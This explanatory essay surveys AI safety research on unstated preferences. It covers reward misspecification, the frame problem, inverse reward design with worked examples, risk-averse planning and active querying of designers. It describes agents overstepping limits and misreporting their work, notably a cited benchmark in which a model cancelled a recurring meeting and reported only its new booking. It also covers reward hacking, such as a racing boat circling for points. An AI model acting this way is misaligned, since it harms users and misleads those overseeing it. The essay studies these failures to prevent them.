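# Inferring unstated preferences from designers' reward choices and the state of the environment

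## Why do reward functions and instructions leave so much unsaid?

People who set a machine a task usually describe what they want done and leave out most of what they want kept as it is. Artificial intelligence researchers study how to recover the missing part, and two examples recur in their work. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does, and the robot acts to get the highest score it can. Alice never thinks of lava, so her formula doesn't penalize it, and when some lies across the shortest route, the robot drives into it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice sends a household robot to a purple door. She doesn't mention the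 vase in the way, and the robot walks straight through it.

Alice does nothing unusual in either story. She had not pictured lava while writing. She forgot the vase largely because it was in plain sight, and people seldom need to state a preference that their surroundings already satisfy. Such preferences are also numerous because, as Shah and colleagues put it, the space of what not to do is much larger than the space of what to do. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) consider a robot waiter that earns one point per dish served, with early points worth more. Such a waiter might track dirt and oil over the furniture, knock over the cabinet of wine bottles, keep serving through a power cut, bring empty plates, or split one dish into several so that it has more to serve. They describe this list as incomplete.

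Alice could write a longer formula that includes a penalty for breaking the vase. But Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that a robot could damage many other things in a room, such as electrical sockets and walls, and that nobody can foresee and penalise every kind of damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one for this problem because listing safety constraints by hand is laborious and brittle. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how many bits of information about a person's real preferences an objective carries. They prove that, under stated conditions, an objective that judges only outcomes needs an impractically large number of bits before a sufficiently capable agent can pursue it safely. Learning the objective from examples does not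 help, because the examples must then supply those bits. The agent in their proof knows its environment and maximises one fixed objective exactly, so the result concerns an extreme case rather than Alice's robot.

As Amodei and colleagues observed, an objective that covers only one aspect of a room amounts to indifference about the rest, so an agent may cause a large disruption for a tiny gain on its task. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a related theorem about a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective rises with only some of them. If optimisation converges, it converges to a state where every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. This happens because the agent can raise its score as long as it can take resources from an omitted attribute and use them for an included one. A vase that is in nobody's way is therefore in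 less danger than one might conclude from the theorem, because breaking it would free no resources.

Instructions in ordinary language have the same gaps. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied prompts, the standing written instructions that developers give to language models. Developers tend to start with a short prompt and add a line each time they see bad behaviour, so their prompts mostly cover what has already gone wrong. Writing everything down also caused problems, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as their number grew. The study tested GPT-4o and other models of its time, so the percentage is probably more out of date than the description of how developers write prompts. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space,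 but does not mean active projects or files with no backup. Across 205 requests of this sort, the best of 16 models met every hidden requirement 48.3% of the time. This figure describes hard cases, because the study kept only requests that at least one leading model failed, and the models could not ask questions.

### The frame problem

A similar problem arose earlier in logic, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed in 1969 that a formal account of an action must also cover what the action does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with a red object in a house. One formula says that painting the object changes its colour, and another says that moving it changes its position. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, we expect it to be blue and in the garden. The formulas imply only that it is in the garden,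 because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. One can add "frame axioms", which state that moving preserves colour and painting preserves position, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N of them, which is close to 1,000 for 20 actions and 50 properties. Logicians instead wanted a default, called the common sense law of inertia, by which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Stating this default precisely took years, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

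Amodei and colleagues noted the similarity to the frame problem in a footnote, and Shah and colleagues borrowed its vocabulary. A *frame condition* is an unstated requirement that something stay as it is while the agent does its task. The logicians' law of inertia does not solve Alice's problem, because it describes what changes, not what should change. Her robot can predict that the vase will break, as Shah and Krasheninnikov stress, but it has no reason to count that as a loss. A blanket preference for no change goes too far the other way. Asked for coffee, a robot with that preference might go out and buy a cup to avoid any effect on the water and the coffee maker. Even the amount of change depends on how the world is described. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a moment when his fridge is on, so flicking one switch changes an astronomical number of properties.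 Amodei and colleagues gave the more practical example of a spinning fan. Whether the fan is constant or constantly changing depends on how one represents the room, so somebody has to choose which properties count.

### One small room

The formal vocabulary is easiest to learn on a gridworld, a toy environment made of square cells. This example has six cells in two rows of three. The robot starts at the top left, the purple door is at the top right, and the vase is in the cell between them. The bottom row is empty.

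A *Markov decision process* describes such a room with states (where the robot is and whether the vase is whole), actions (a step up, down, left or right), transition probabilities, a reward function and a horizon. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. Here every step works, so each chance is 0 or 1. The horizon is the number of steps the robot has, say four. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state at each time. A *trajectory*, written ξ, is one run through the room. The only two that matter here are the straight path, which takes two steps and breaks the vase, and the detour along the bottom row, which takes four and breaks nothing.

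A *feature* is a measured property to which a reward function gives a weight. Let the features be doors reached, steps taken and vases broken, and write the list as φ(ξ). The straight route has φ = (1, 2, 1) and the detour φ = (1, 4, 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both use *linear* rewards, which multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results:

r(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ)

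With weights w = (10, −1, 0), the straight route earns 10×1 − 1×2 + 0×1 = 8 and the detour earns 10 − 4 = 6.

Those weights are Alice's *proxy reward*, the one she wrote. Her *true reward*, which nobody has written down, would express everything she wants. Suppose it is (10, −1, −5). Then the straight route is worth 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 and the detour is still worth 6. A robot that maximises the proxy goes straight and gets 6 − 3 = 3 less true reward than it would have by taking the detour. This difference is called *regret*.

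The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that its task did not require. Side effects happen when the designer fails to give proper weight to something that matters, as when the waiter topples the wine cabinet. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails the true reward. It happens when the designer rewards a stand-in for the goal and the agent can score well on the stand-in without achieving the goal, as when the waiter splits the dishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention two stock cases of hacking: a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust in order to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles for points instead of finishing. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects and reward hacking as separate research problems.

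Both problems also occur outside toy environments. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven language models handled 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. They made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first; without those, the share among successful runs was 4.1%. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 cases in which an agent's task conflicts with one already under way. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and made the other one fail. One model, asked to book an eight-seat room, cancelled a recurring team meeting that held the only suitable one and reported only the new booking. Every case contains a conflict, so 44.5% is not an estimate of how often this happens in an ordinary office. An explicit instruction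 to leave existing tasks alone lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero, so leaving that preference unstated explains only part of the problem.

### Reasoning back from a choice

Suppose the robot could first watch Alice cross the room herself, and she took the detour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain this kind of behaviour. People do not always take their best option, so the inference needs a model of error. The usual model treats a person as *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so better options are more likely.

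P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(ξ′)), where the sum runs over all the available trajectories ξ′

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a large β she almost always picks the best. If β = 1 and the two routes are the only options, an Alice who doesn't care about vases, with weights (10, −1, 0), takes the detour with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁸) ≈ 0.12. An Alice with weights (10, −1, −5) takes it with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e³) ≈ 0.95.

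Bayes' rule turns these figures into a verdict on the candidates. It multiplies the *prior*, the probability a candidate had before the evidence, by the probability of the evidence under that candidate, and then rescales so that the results sum to one:

P(w | ξ) = P(ξ | w) P(w) / Σ P(ξ | w′) P(w′)

If each Alice started with a probability of 0.5, the careful one now has a probability of (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89. The full set of updated probabilities is called the *posterior*.

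The 0.89 depends a good deal on its assumptions. If β = 0.1, meaning Alice wanders nearly at random, the same detour raises the probability of the careful candidate only to 0.56. The detour is also poor evidence of how much she minds broken vases. It is 95% likely if their weight is −5 and almost certain if it is −50, so one walk barely distinguishes a mild dislike from a strong one. And if the true reward is not on the list of candidates, it cannot be selected, whatever Alice does.

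A demonstration takes somebody's time and covers only what the demonstrator happened to do. The proxy reward and the state of the world are two other kinds of evidence, and both are already available when the agent starts work. *Inverse reward design* treats the proxy reward as a noisily rational choice by a designer who had certain surroundings in mind (the *training environment*) and may never have considered the *test environment* where the agent ends up. *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* starts from one observed state, such as a room with its vase still whole, and considers what people must have wanted for their past behaviour to have left it that way. Both methods compare candidate rewards by how likely they make the evidence, which is the same kind of comparison that Alice's detour allowed. We can therefore ask of each method which true rewards its evidence rules out and which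 it leaves open.

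## How does inverse reward design work out what a designer meant?

When Alice writes a reward function for her robot, she pictures the places where it will work, knows roughly what should happen there, and looks for a formula that will bring it about. Inverse reward design works backwards from the formula she chose to infer what she wanted.

Her problem has a history in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function makes an agent score highest on a separate measure, which they called fitness. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives the highest expected fitness across the environments the agent might land in, and it can look quite different from the fitness measure. In one experiment, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid earned a point of fitness for each step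 on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned nothing, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst. So even a designer with perfect judgement may do best to write down something other than what she cares about, because the agent learns slowly and the reward can give it useful hints.

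Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept this set-up but moved the weakness from the agent to the designer, whose mistakes make the proxy reward differ from the true reward. Researchers still work on the forward problem too. *RDA* (2026) describes a search for the reward function whose learned behaviour best matches a text or video instruction.

### Turning the design problem round

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a reward design problem as having four parts. A tilde marks anything on the designer's side of the problem.

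- r\*, the true reward.
- M̃, the training environment, described as a Markov decision process with the reward left out.
- R̃, the set of proxy rewards the designer could write.
- π(ξ | r̃, M̃), an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory ξ when the agent gets proxy r̃ in M̃.

The designer picks an r̃ from R̃ so that the resulting behaviour scores well on r\*. In the inverse problem, the agent has r̃, M̃, R̃ and π, and must infer r\* from a set R of candidates. R and R̃ need not be the same set. For example, Alice's formulas might mention only dirt and grass, while the candidates for what she wants also include a weight on lava.

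The agent therefore has to know the training environment, M̃. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave two readings of M̃. It can be the actual environment in which the designer tested the system and adjusted the reward until the system behaved well, in which case there is a record of it. Or it can be the environment the designer had in mind, which the agent then has to estimate as well. The model treats M̃ as given, and Hadfield-Menell added that this leaves out potentially a lot of information, because designers tend to choose test environments that bring out what they think is important.

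Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is likely to write a proxy to the extent that it produces behaviour that scores well under the true reward *in the training environment*. If two candidate rewards would have led to the same behaviour there, the agent should treat them as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. Alice's formula gives lava a weight of zero, but her map had no lava, so a weight of −100 would have made the robot behave the same way. The zero is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

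### The probability of a proxy

To turn this into a formula, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use noisy rationality twice. The designer expects the agent to be noisily rational about the proxy weights w̃:

π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(w̃·φ(ξ))

(The paper prints a plain w here, but the weights must be those of the proxy, because they are the ones the agent receives.) Averaging the features over these trajectories gives φ̃, the feature counts that the proxy can be expected to produce in the training environment. The designer, in turn, is noisily rational about which proxy to write. She is more likely to choose one whose resulting behaviour is good by the true weights w\*:

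P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward) = exp(β w\*·φ̃)

A large β means that she is a reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over candidates w for the true weights:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w)

P(w) is the prior. Z̃(w) is the normalising constant, which sums exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃.

Suppose Alice's training map offers two routes to the target, a long one of 6 dirt cells and a short one of 4 cells, 3 of which are grass. Every step loses 1 point. She writes a proxy that subtracts another point for each grass cell, so the long route scores −6 and the short one scores −4 − 3 = −7. The robot takes the long route. For simplicity, assume that the robot always takes the route with the higher proxy score, and that the only other proxy Alice considered would have sent it the short way.

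The robot initially considers it equally likely that Alice's true penalty for a grass cell is 2 or that she doesn't mind grass and the penalty is 0. If the true penalty is 2, the long route is worth −6 to her and the short one −4 − 6 = −10. With β = 1, the probability that she writes a proxy that picks the long route is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.982. If the true penalty is 0, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.119. The posterior probability that she minds grass is then 0.982/(0.982 + 0.119) ≈ 0.89.

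The calculation doesn't use the penalty of 1 that Alice actually wrote. Any penalty above two thirds of a point would have sent the robot the same way, so all such penalties count as the same evidence. The numerator is e⁻⁶ for both candidates because the long route has no grass on it. Only the denominator differs between them, because it includes the route Alice could have had but rejected. Listeners similarly consider what a speaker could have said when they take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are.

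Suppose every candidate also has a lava weight. Both routes cross zero lava cells, so this weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. It drops out, and its posterior is identical to its prior. The robot ends up fairly confident about grass and completely ignorant about lava, as it should, because Alice's formula revealed nothing about lava. This holds if the prior treats lava and grass as unrelated. If the robot starts out believing that people who dislike grass also dislike lava, learning about grass also changes its beliefs about lava.

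### Why the sum is hard, and two ways round it

With two proxies, Z̃(w) has two terms, but real weights can take any value, so the sum has infinitely many. Computing each term requires solving a planning problem to find how an agent with that proxy reward would behave. Statisticians call a likelihood like this *doubly intractable*. Standard sampling methods only compare candidates with each other, so the constant that makes the posterior sum to one cancels, but Z̃(w) does not because it differs for every candidate w.

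One approximation replaces the infinite sum with a random sample of proxies w₁, w₂ and so on. The agent plans with each of them in the training environment and records the feature counts φᵢ. It also plans with the candidate w itself, which gives φ_w:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

The published paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leaves β out of the first term, but Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), includes β there. The term itself was included because it helped in practice. The thesis suggests that it helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials tends to dominate the sum, and no proxy can produce behavior that scores higher under w than w itself does, so leaving this term out risks missing most of the total. The agent has to compute each φᵢ only once, so a thousand sampled proxies and five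 thousand candidates take six thousand planning runs. That is feasible on a small grid, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify planning inside the inference as a bottleneck for more complex problems.

The other approximation adds up over trajectories, not proxies:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

With this constant, the likelihood of a candidate becomes [exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β. The bracketed term is the likelihood that inverse reinforcement learning would assign to one demonstration with feature counts φ̃, so raising it to the power β is equivalent to seeing β such demonstrations. The agent can therefore plan with the proxy in the training environment, treat the result as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. β is larger when the agent trusts her more as a designer.

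In the grass example, the two constants are equal when β = 1 because each proxy corresponds to one route. At β = 2 they differ slightly. The exact posterior for the grass penalty is 0.982, and the posterior from two imaginary demonstrations is 0.985.

Hadfield-Menell argues in the thesis that Alice often can't give demonstrations herself, so it helps that she can write a formula and let the agent turn it into demonstrations. Nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by operating its motors directly, and there may be no sensible reward that explains a clumsy demonstration. A reward function always makes some behaviour optimal, and the computer finds that behaviour. Alice's job is also easier than in ordinary reward design, because her formula only has to work on one map, not in every situation the robot might meet.

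### Where the caution comes from

So far the robot has beliefs about what Alice wants but no rule for acting on them. Suppose a test map has two routes to the target. One is 4 cells long and crosses one lava cell, and the other is 6 cells of dirt. The robot gives equal probability to lava weights of −20, 0 and +20.

| Route | Lava weight −20 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +20 | Mean | Worst case |
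|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cells, one of them lava | −24 | −4 | +16 | −4 | −24 |
| 6 cells of dirt | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises expected reward drives into the lava, because the expected reward is −4 for lava and −6 for dirt. A robot that took Alice's formula literally would do the same. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is the same as maximising the mean of the distribution, so the uncertainty found by inference doesn't affect the robot's choice. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the dirt, because its worst-case reward is −6, compared with −24 for lava. This caution comes from risk aversion, which someone has to choose and defend separately from the inference that supplies the uncertainty.

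Filan pressed Hadfield-Menell on that choice, since maximising expected utility is the standard account of rational action. Hadfield-Menell agreed that, given the robot's information, the red cells could as easily be a magic carpet to the target as lava. Filan replied that a magic carpet would be a surprise about how the world works. In a cleaner case, the robot knows it can cross lava unharmed, but people would burn their hands on it afterwards, and the robot doesn't know how much anyone would mind.

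Hadfield-Menell defended risk aversion as a way to bring in something we know but the model lacks, which is that unforeseen things can be catastrophic. The paper used a bell-shaped prior, which makes very good and very bad surprises equally likely, and Hadfield-Menell called this lazy. One could instead write a prior with more weight on disasters, and planning for the worst is a way to get that effect without specifying it exactly. A small shift would be enough in the lava example. Planning by the mean favours the lava route only while the average lava weight is above −2, so a robot that gave −20 a probability of 0.40 and +20 a probability of 0.27 would already go round, with no risk aversion. I find this the more persuasive justification for caution because it rests on a claim one can check, that the things designers fail to think of are more often bad than good.

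### Planning for the worst case

A real posterior covers infinitely many weights, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a finite set of samples {wᵢ} from it and plan against the worst of them. One version takes the minimum once for the whole trajectory:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The other takes it separately at every step, with s_t for the state at step t:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of Σ_t min over i of wᵢ·φ(s_t)

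The per-step version is more conservative, because a different sample can be the worst one at each step. Suppose a 4-cell route crosses one lava cell and one swamp cell, both new to the robot, and the robot has drawn only two samples. In one, lava is worth −20 and swamp +20, and in the other the values are reversed. Over the whole trajectory, the lava and swamp values cancel, so the route scores −4 under either sample and looks harmless. Step by step, the robot counts both lava and swamp at −20, and the route scores −44. Per-step planning can therefore account for the possibility that both are terrible, which was in the posterior even though neither sample contained it.

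Drawing more samples makes the inference more accurate but also makes the robot more cautious. The worst of a finite sample sits near some low percentile of the distribution, so the rule roughly optimises what is called *value at risk* in finance, as Hadfield-Menell notes in the thesis. With a bell-shaped posterior, the worst of 10 samples lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 1,000 about 3.2.

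### Compared with what?

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that finding out why took a long time. Adding the same number to the value of every trajectory doesn't change any choices, so the posterior can't be used to distinguish a reward function from a copy that gives every trajectory 30 points less. As a result, each sampled reward function includes a constant chosen more or less at random. These constants affect planning for the worst case but not planning for the mean, because, as Filan pointed out, they shift the mean value of every route equally.

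Suppose that in the lava table, the sampler takes 30 points off every route's score in the sample where lava is worth +20. The lava route now scores −14 in that sample and the dirt route −36. The lava route is still 22 points better, but the dirt route's worst case is now −36 and the lava route's is still −24, so the robot drives into the lava.

The remedy is to give all the samples a common reference point, by subtracting from each one its own value cᵢ for some agreed comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

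- *The initial state.* Every sample gives the starting position the same value, and a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- *The training feature counts.* Every sample gives the same value to the behaviour that the proxy produced in the training environment, and a very uncertain robot tries to reproduce that behaviour.
- *All the other trajectories.* Here cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ, and the robot looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

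In the example, the training behaviour was a walk over 6 dirt cells. Relative to that walk, the dirt route scores 0 under every sample, and the lava route scores −18, +2 and +22. The lava route's worst case is −18, compared with 0 for the dirt route, and the stray 30 points no longer affect the scores.

The reference point cannot be inferred, because it determines what the robot does when inference gives no answer. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described it as the place where the designer puts in the predictable part of the robot's behaviour. Changing the reference point can reverse the robot's decision. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) gave agents a demonstration that crossed only white cells and left the penalty for red cells uncertain. An agent that guarded against low total reward took a shortcut through a red cell,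 since white cells might also carry a high penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. An agent that guarded against doing worse than the demonstrator avoided red cells altogether. Both agents had the same posterior and were as risk-averse as the method allows.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated grids with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared robots that used inverse reward design, with either approximation, to a robot that took the proxy literally.

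In the *side-effect* condition, as in the worked example, the robot has a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, but the training map contains no lava.

The *reward-hacking* condition gives the robot two sensors, each with its own features for dirt, grass and target. In training they always agree. On the test map, the sensor that the proxy relies on reads lava as the target, while the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes the proxy literally heads for the lava if it is closer than the real target. Suppose Alice put a weight of 10 on the first sensor's target reading and 0 on the second's. Weights of 0 and 10, or 5 and 5, would have produced the same behaviour in training. A real target is worth 10 under all three, but a lava cell is worth 10, 0 or 5, before counting the grass reading. Worst-case planning values the lava cell at 0, but the inference helps somewhat even without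 risk aversion, because the cell's mean value is only 5.

Both conditions are made easier by features that let the robot tell lava apart from everything else. In the two *latent-terrain* conditions, no feature stands for lava. Instead, each cell gives the robot 50 numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. The designer wants +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava exists. With *raw observations*, she uses 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains to fit a linear formula that predicts these rewards from the 50 numbers. With *classifier features*, she trains a program to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attaches the rewards to the labels. Either way, lava gets whatever reward the formula or the labels happen to produce.

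The robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, and the results with raw observations were similar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published these results as bar charts without exact figures, and the thesis reprints the charts. Every method had much more difficulty with classifier features. Lava cells were scattered about the map, so there was a good chance that the classifier would label at least one as a target. Inference was also harder because the classifier had already sorted the terrain into the familiar categories.

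These results support the idea, but three features of the experiment make them look better than they are. First, the team chose its planning method in a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, the same two it then reported results on. Per-step minimisation and the training-count reference point did best in that comparison, and the team suspects the latter did so because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. Second, the experiment counted only contacts with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The team didn't report how long the detours were or how often the robot reached the target. Third, the experiment compared the method only with the literal robot. A much simpler program that avoided any terrain it had not seen in training might have done as well in the side-effect condition. It would have had more difficulty with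 the two sensors, where each reading is familiar on its own and only the combination is new.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the candidates may not include the true reward, for example if the only features are the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour. A weighted sum of those values probably can't express what Alice wants, in which case the posterior will be spread over candidates that are all wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that a designer's errors are random, but real errors may be systematic.

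### The unforeseen pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that their own planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the unfamiliar cell holds a pot of gold, the robot walks round that too. In the lava example, taking the dirt route saves 18 points if the cell is worth −20, but loses 2 if it is worth nothing and 22 if it is worth +20. When the three values are equally likely, the dirt route loses 2 points per trip on average, the gap between the two means in the table. The inference cannot help here, because the training map contained no gold either.

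How serious this is depends on the job. Brown and colleagues cite the avoidance of unfamiliar red flooring, in case it is lava, as an example of excessive caution. They contrast a self-driving car that meets an unknown object on the road, which should slow down or steer round it, with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown floor pattern, which can reasonably carry on. A car that attended only to the worst case might never merge onto a busy motorway. Their own method replaces the worst case with a mixture:

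λ × (mean reward) + (1 − λ) × (mean reward over the worst few per cent of cases)

The agent ignores risk at λ = 1 and considers only the bad tail at λ = 0. If the tail in the lava example is the worst third of cases, the lava route scores −4λ − 24(1 − λ), which beats the dirt route's −6 only when λ is above 0.9. In a test about replacing machine parts, where neglect usually did little harm but was occasionally ruinous, Brown and colleagues found that giving up a little average reward greatly improved results in the tail. Their method accepts a posterior from inverse reward design, although they tested it only with a prior and with demonstrations. A person still has to set λ for each job.

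More recently, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also plan for the worst case, but without inferring a posterior. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy, measured over the situations that an existing *reference policy* visits, and they plan against the worst reward function that fits. A lower r makes the agent more cautious. Across five test environments, their method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalises departures from the reference policy. The correlation puts no limit on how bad the reward could be in situations the reference policy never visits, so an agent of this kind would leave the gold alone for much the same reason as the robot in Lavaland. Their guarantee of improvement covers only agents that stay within the situations the reference policy visits.

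No planning rule can tell gold from lava when the evidence for both is the same. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) treats tracking uncertainty, hedging against it, and asking people for more input as separate lines of research. The last is for an agent too uncertain to know how to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea the following year.

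## Can the agent learn more by asking the designer?

A finished reward function is evidence of which behaviour its designer thought best in the training environment. It doesn't show how she would rank the others, and in a new environment the agent may have to choose between two of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates the problem with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight). Her first proxy counts only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight. Alice would rather have the $7 nonstop, so she adds a penalty of 5 per stop, and the agent picks the nonstop. She hasn't thought about red-eyes, so her reward function has no penalty for them, and on the next set of flights the agent buys one because it is cheaper.

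Three flights that fit this story are:

| Price | Stops | Overnight | Worth to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | −6 − 5 − 3 = −14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | −7 − 3 = −10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | −8 − 5 = −13 |

With inverse reward design, the agent learns a little about red-eyes from the final proxy. If the price and stop weights are right, a red-eye penalty above 6 would have made the $8 flight best, so Alice's penalty is probably lower than that. But the $7 flight is best under every penalty from 0 to 6. Suppose the agent must next choose between two nonstop flights, one overnight for $6 and one during the day for $8. The right choice depends on whether the penalty is above 2, and the agent can't tell that from the proxy. Having Alice write another proxy for the same three flights wouldn't help, since she would aim for the $7 flight again.

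The agent can learn more by limiting which rewards Alice can choose. It offers her two, neither of which penalises stops. The first counts only the price, so the agent would buy the $6 flight. The second also subtracts 3 for a red-eye, which gives the flights scores of −9, −10 and −8, so the agent would buy the $8 one. Alice wants neither flight, but she scores the $8 flight at −13 and the $6 flight at −14, so she picks the second reward. Unless she made a mistake, her red-eye penalty must be more than 2, and the agent can now buy the daytime ticket.

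A designer who never errs can give five different answers when asked to pick the best of five rewards. If the agent asks her to compare them in pairs instead, it can learn her whole ranking, which is one of 120 possible orders. Short lists also make the calculation easier, because the normalising constant, which was hard to compute in ordinary inverse reward design, has only one term for each reward on the list.

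### Choosing the question

The agent picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. It measures uncertainty as entropy, H, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome known in advance has none.

gain = H(answer) − average over candidate rewards of H(answer, given that candidate)

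Suppose the agent thinks Alice's red-eye penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and that β = 1. In the question above, she picks the reward that buys the $8 flight with probability 0.12 if the penalty is 0, and 0.73 if it is 3. The average is 0.43, so her answer has an entropy of about 0.98 bits. Even if the agent knew her penalty, her errors would leave 0.53 bits of entropy if it is 0 and 0.84 if it is 3, an average of 0.68. The gain is 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits. The subtraction keeps the agent from asking pointless questions. If two overnight flights are equally good to Alice whatever she thinks of red-eyes, she picks each with probability 0.5. Her answer has one bit of entropy, but all of it would remain if the agent knew her penalty, so the gain is zero.

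There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100, too many to score, so the agent builds the list greedily. It starts with a random reward and keeps adding whichever one raises the gain most, which takes a few hundred evaluations. It has already computed how it would behave under every reward in the pool, so it doesn't need to plan while Alice waits.

Long lists of this kind, known as *discrete queries*, could be hard for a person to answer, because two rewards may lead to behaviours that differ in many ways at once. In a *feature query*, the agent instead fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set one or a few, perhaps by moving a slider and watching what the agent does. The fixed weights determine which trade-off she sees. For example, with the stop penalty fixed at zero, the red-eye slider determines whether the agent chooses the $6 or the $8 flight. The agent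 uses information gain to choose both the free features and the fixed weights.

The team tested these questions on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The agent asked 20 questions about one training environment, and the team measured its regret in 100 new ones. They compared this with "full" inverse reward design, in which the designer chose from every available proxy each time. The full version did better on the first question, but small queries chosen at random did better after as few as five questions. Choices from the full set quickly reveal the best behaviour in training, and later ones add little. Questions chosen for their information gain did much better than random ones, and the greedy search did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries.

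In another test, the true reward also contained hundreds of products of features. For example, an overnight leg could matter more on a flight with a layover, which no linear reward can express. The agent asked only about linear rewards but still recovered the true reward well, because the inference uses the behaviour that each proxy produces, not its formula. When the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its posterior became narrow but its regret stayed high, so a narrow posterior does not show that the true reward is among the candidates.

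A program standing in for Alice answered all of these questions, and it erred in exactly the way and at the rate that the agent assumed, so I would treat the results as a best case. Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method also learns nothing about features, such as lava, that are missing from the training environment.

Liampas (2023) worked on that limitation in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The agent collects environments it meets in use, asks the same question about each one, and plans cautiously in the meantime. When new features kept appearing from one batch to the next, the agent reached its best performance after about 40 simulated answers. This would be laborious for a person, who would have to answer every question separately for each environment. Liampas tried asking for a single answer to cover a whole batch, but the posterior then failed to settle on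 one reward.

### A separate reward for each environment

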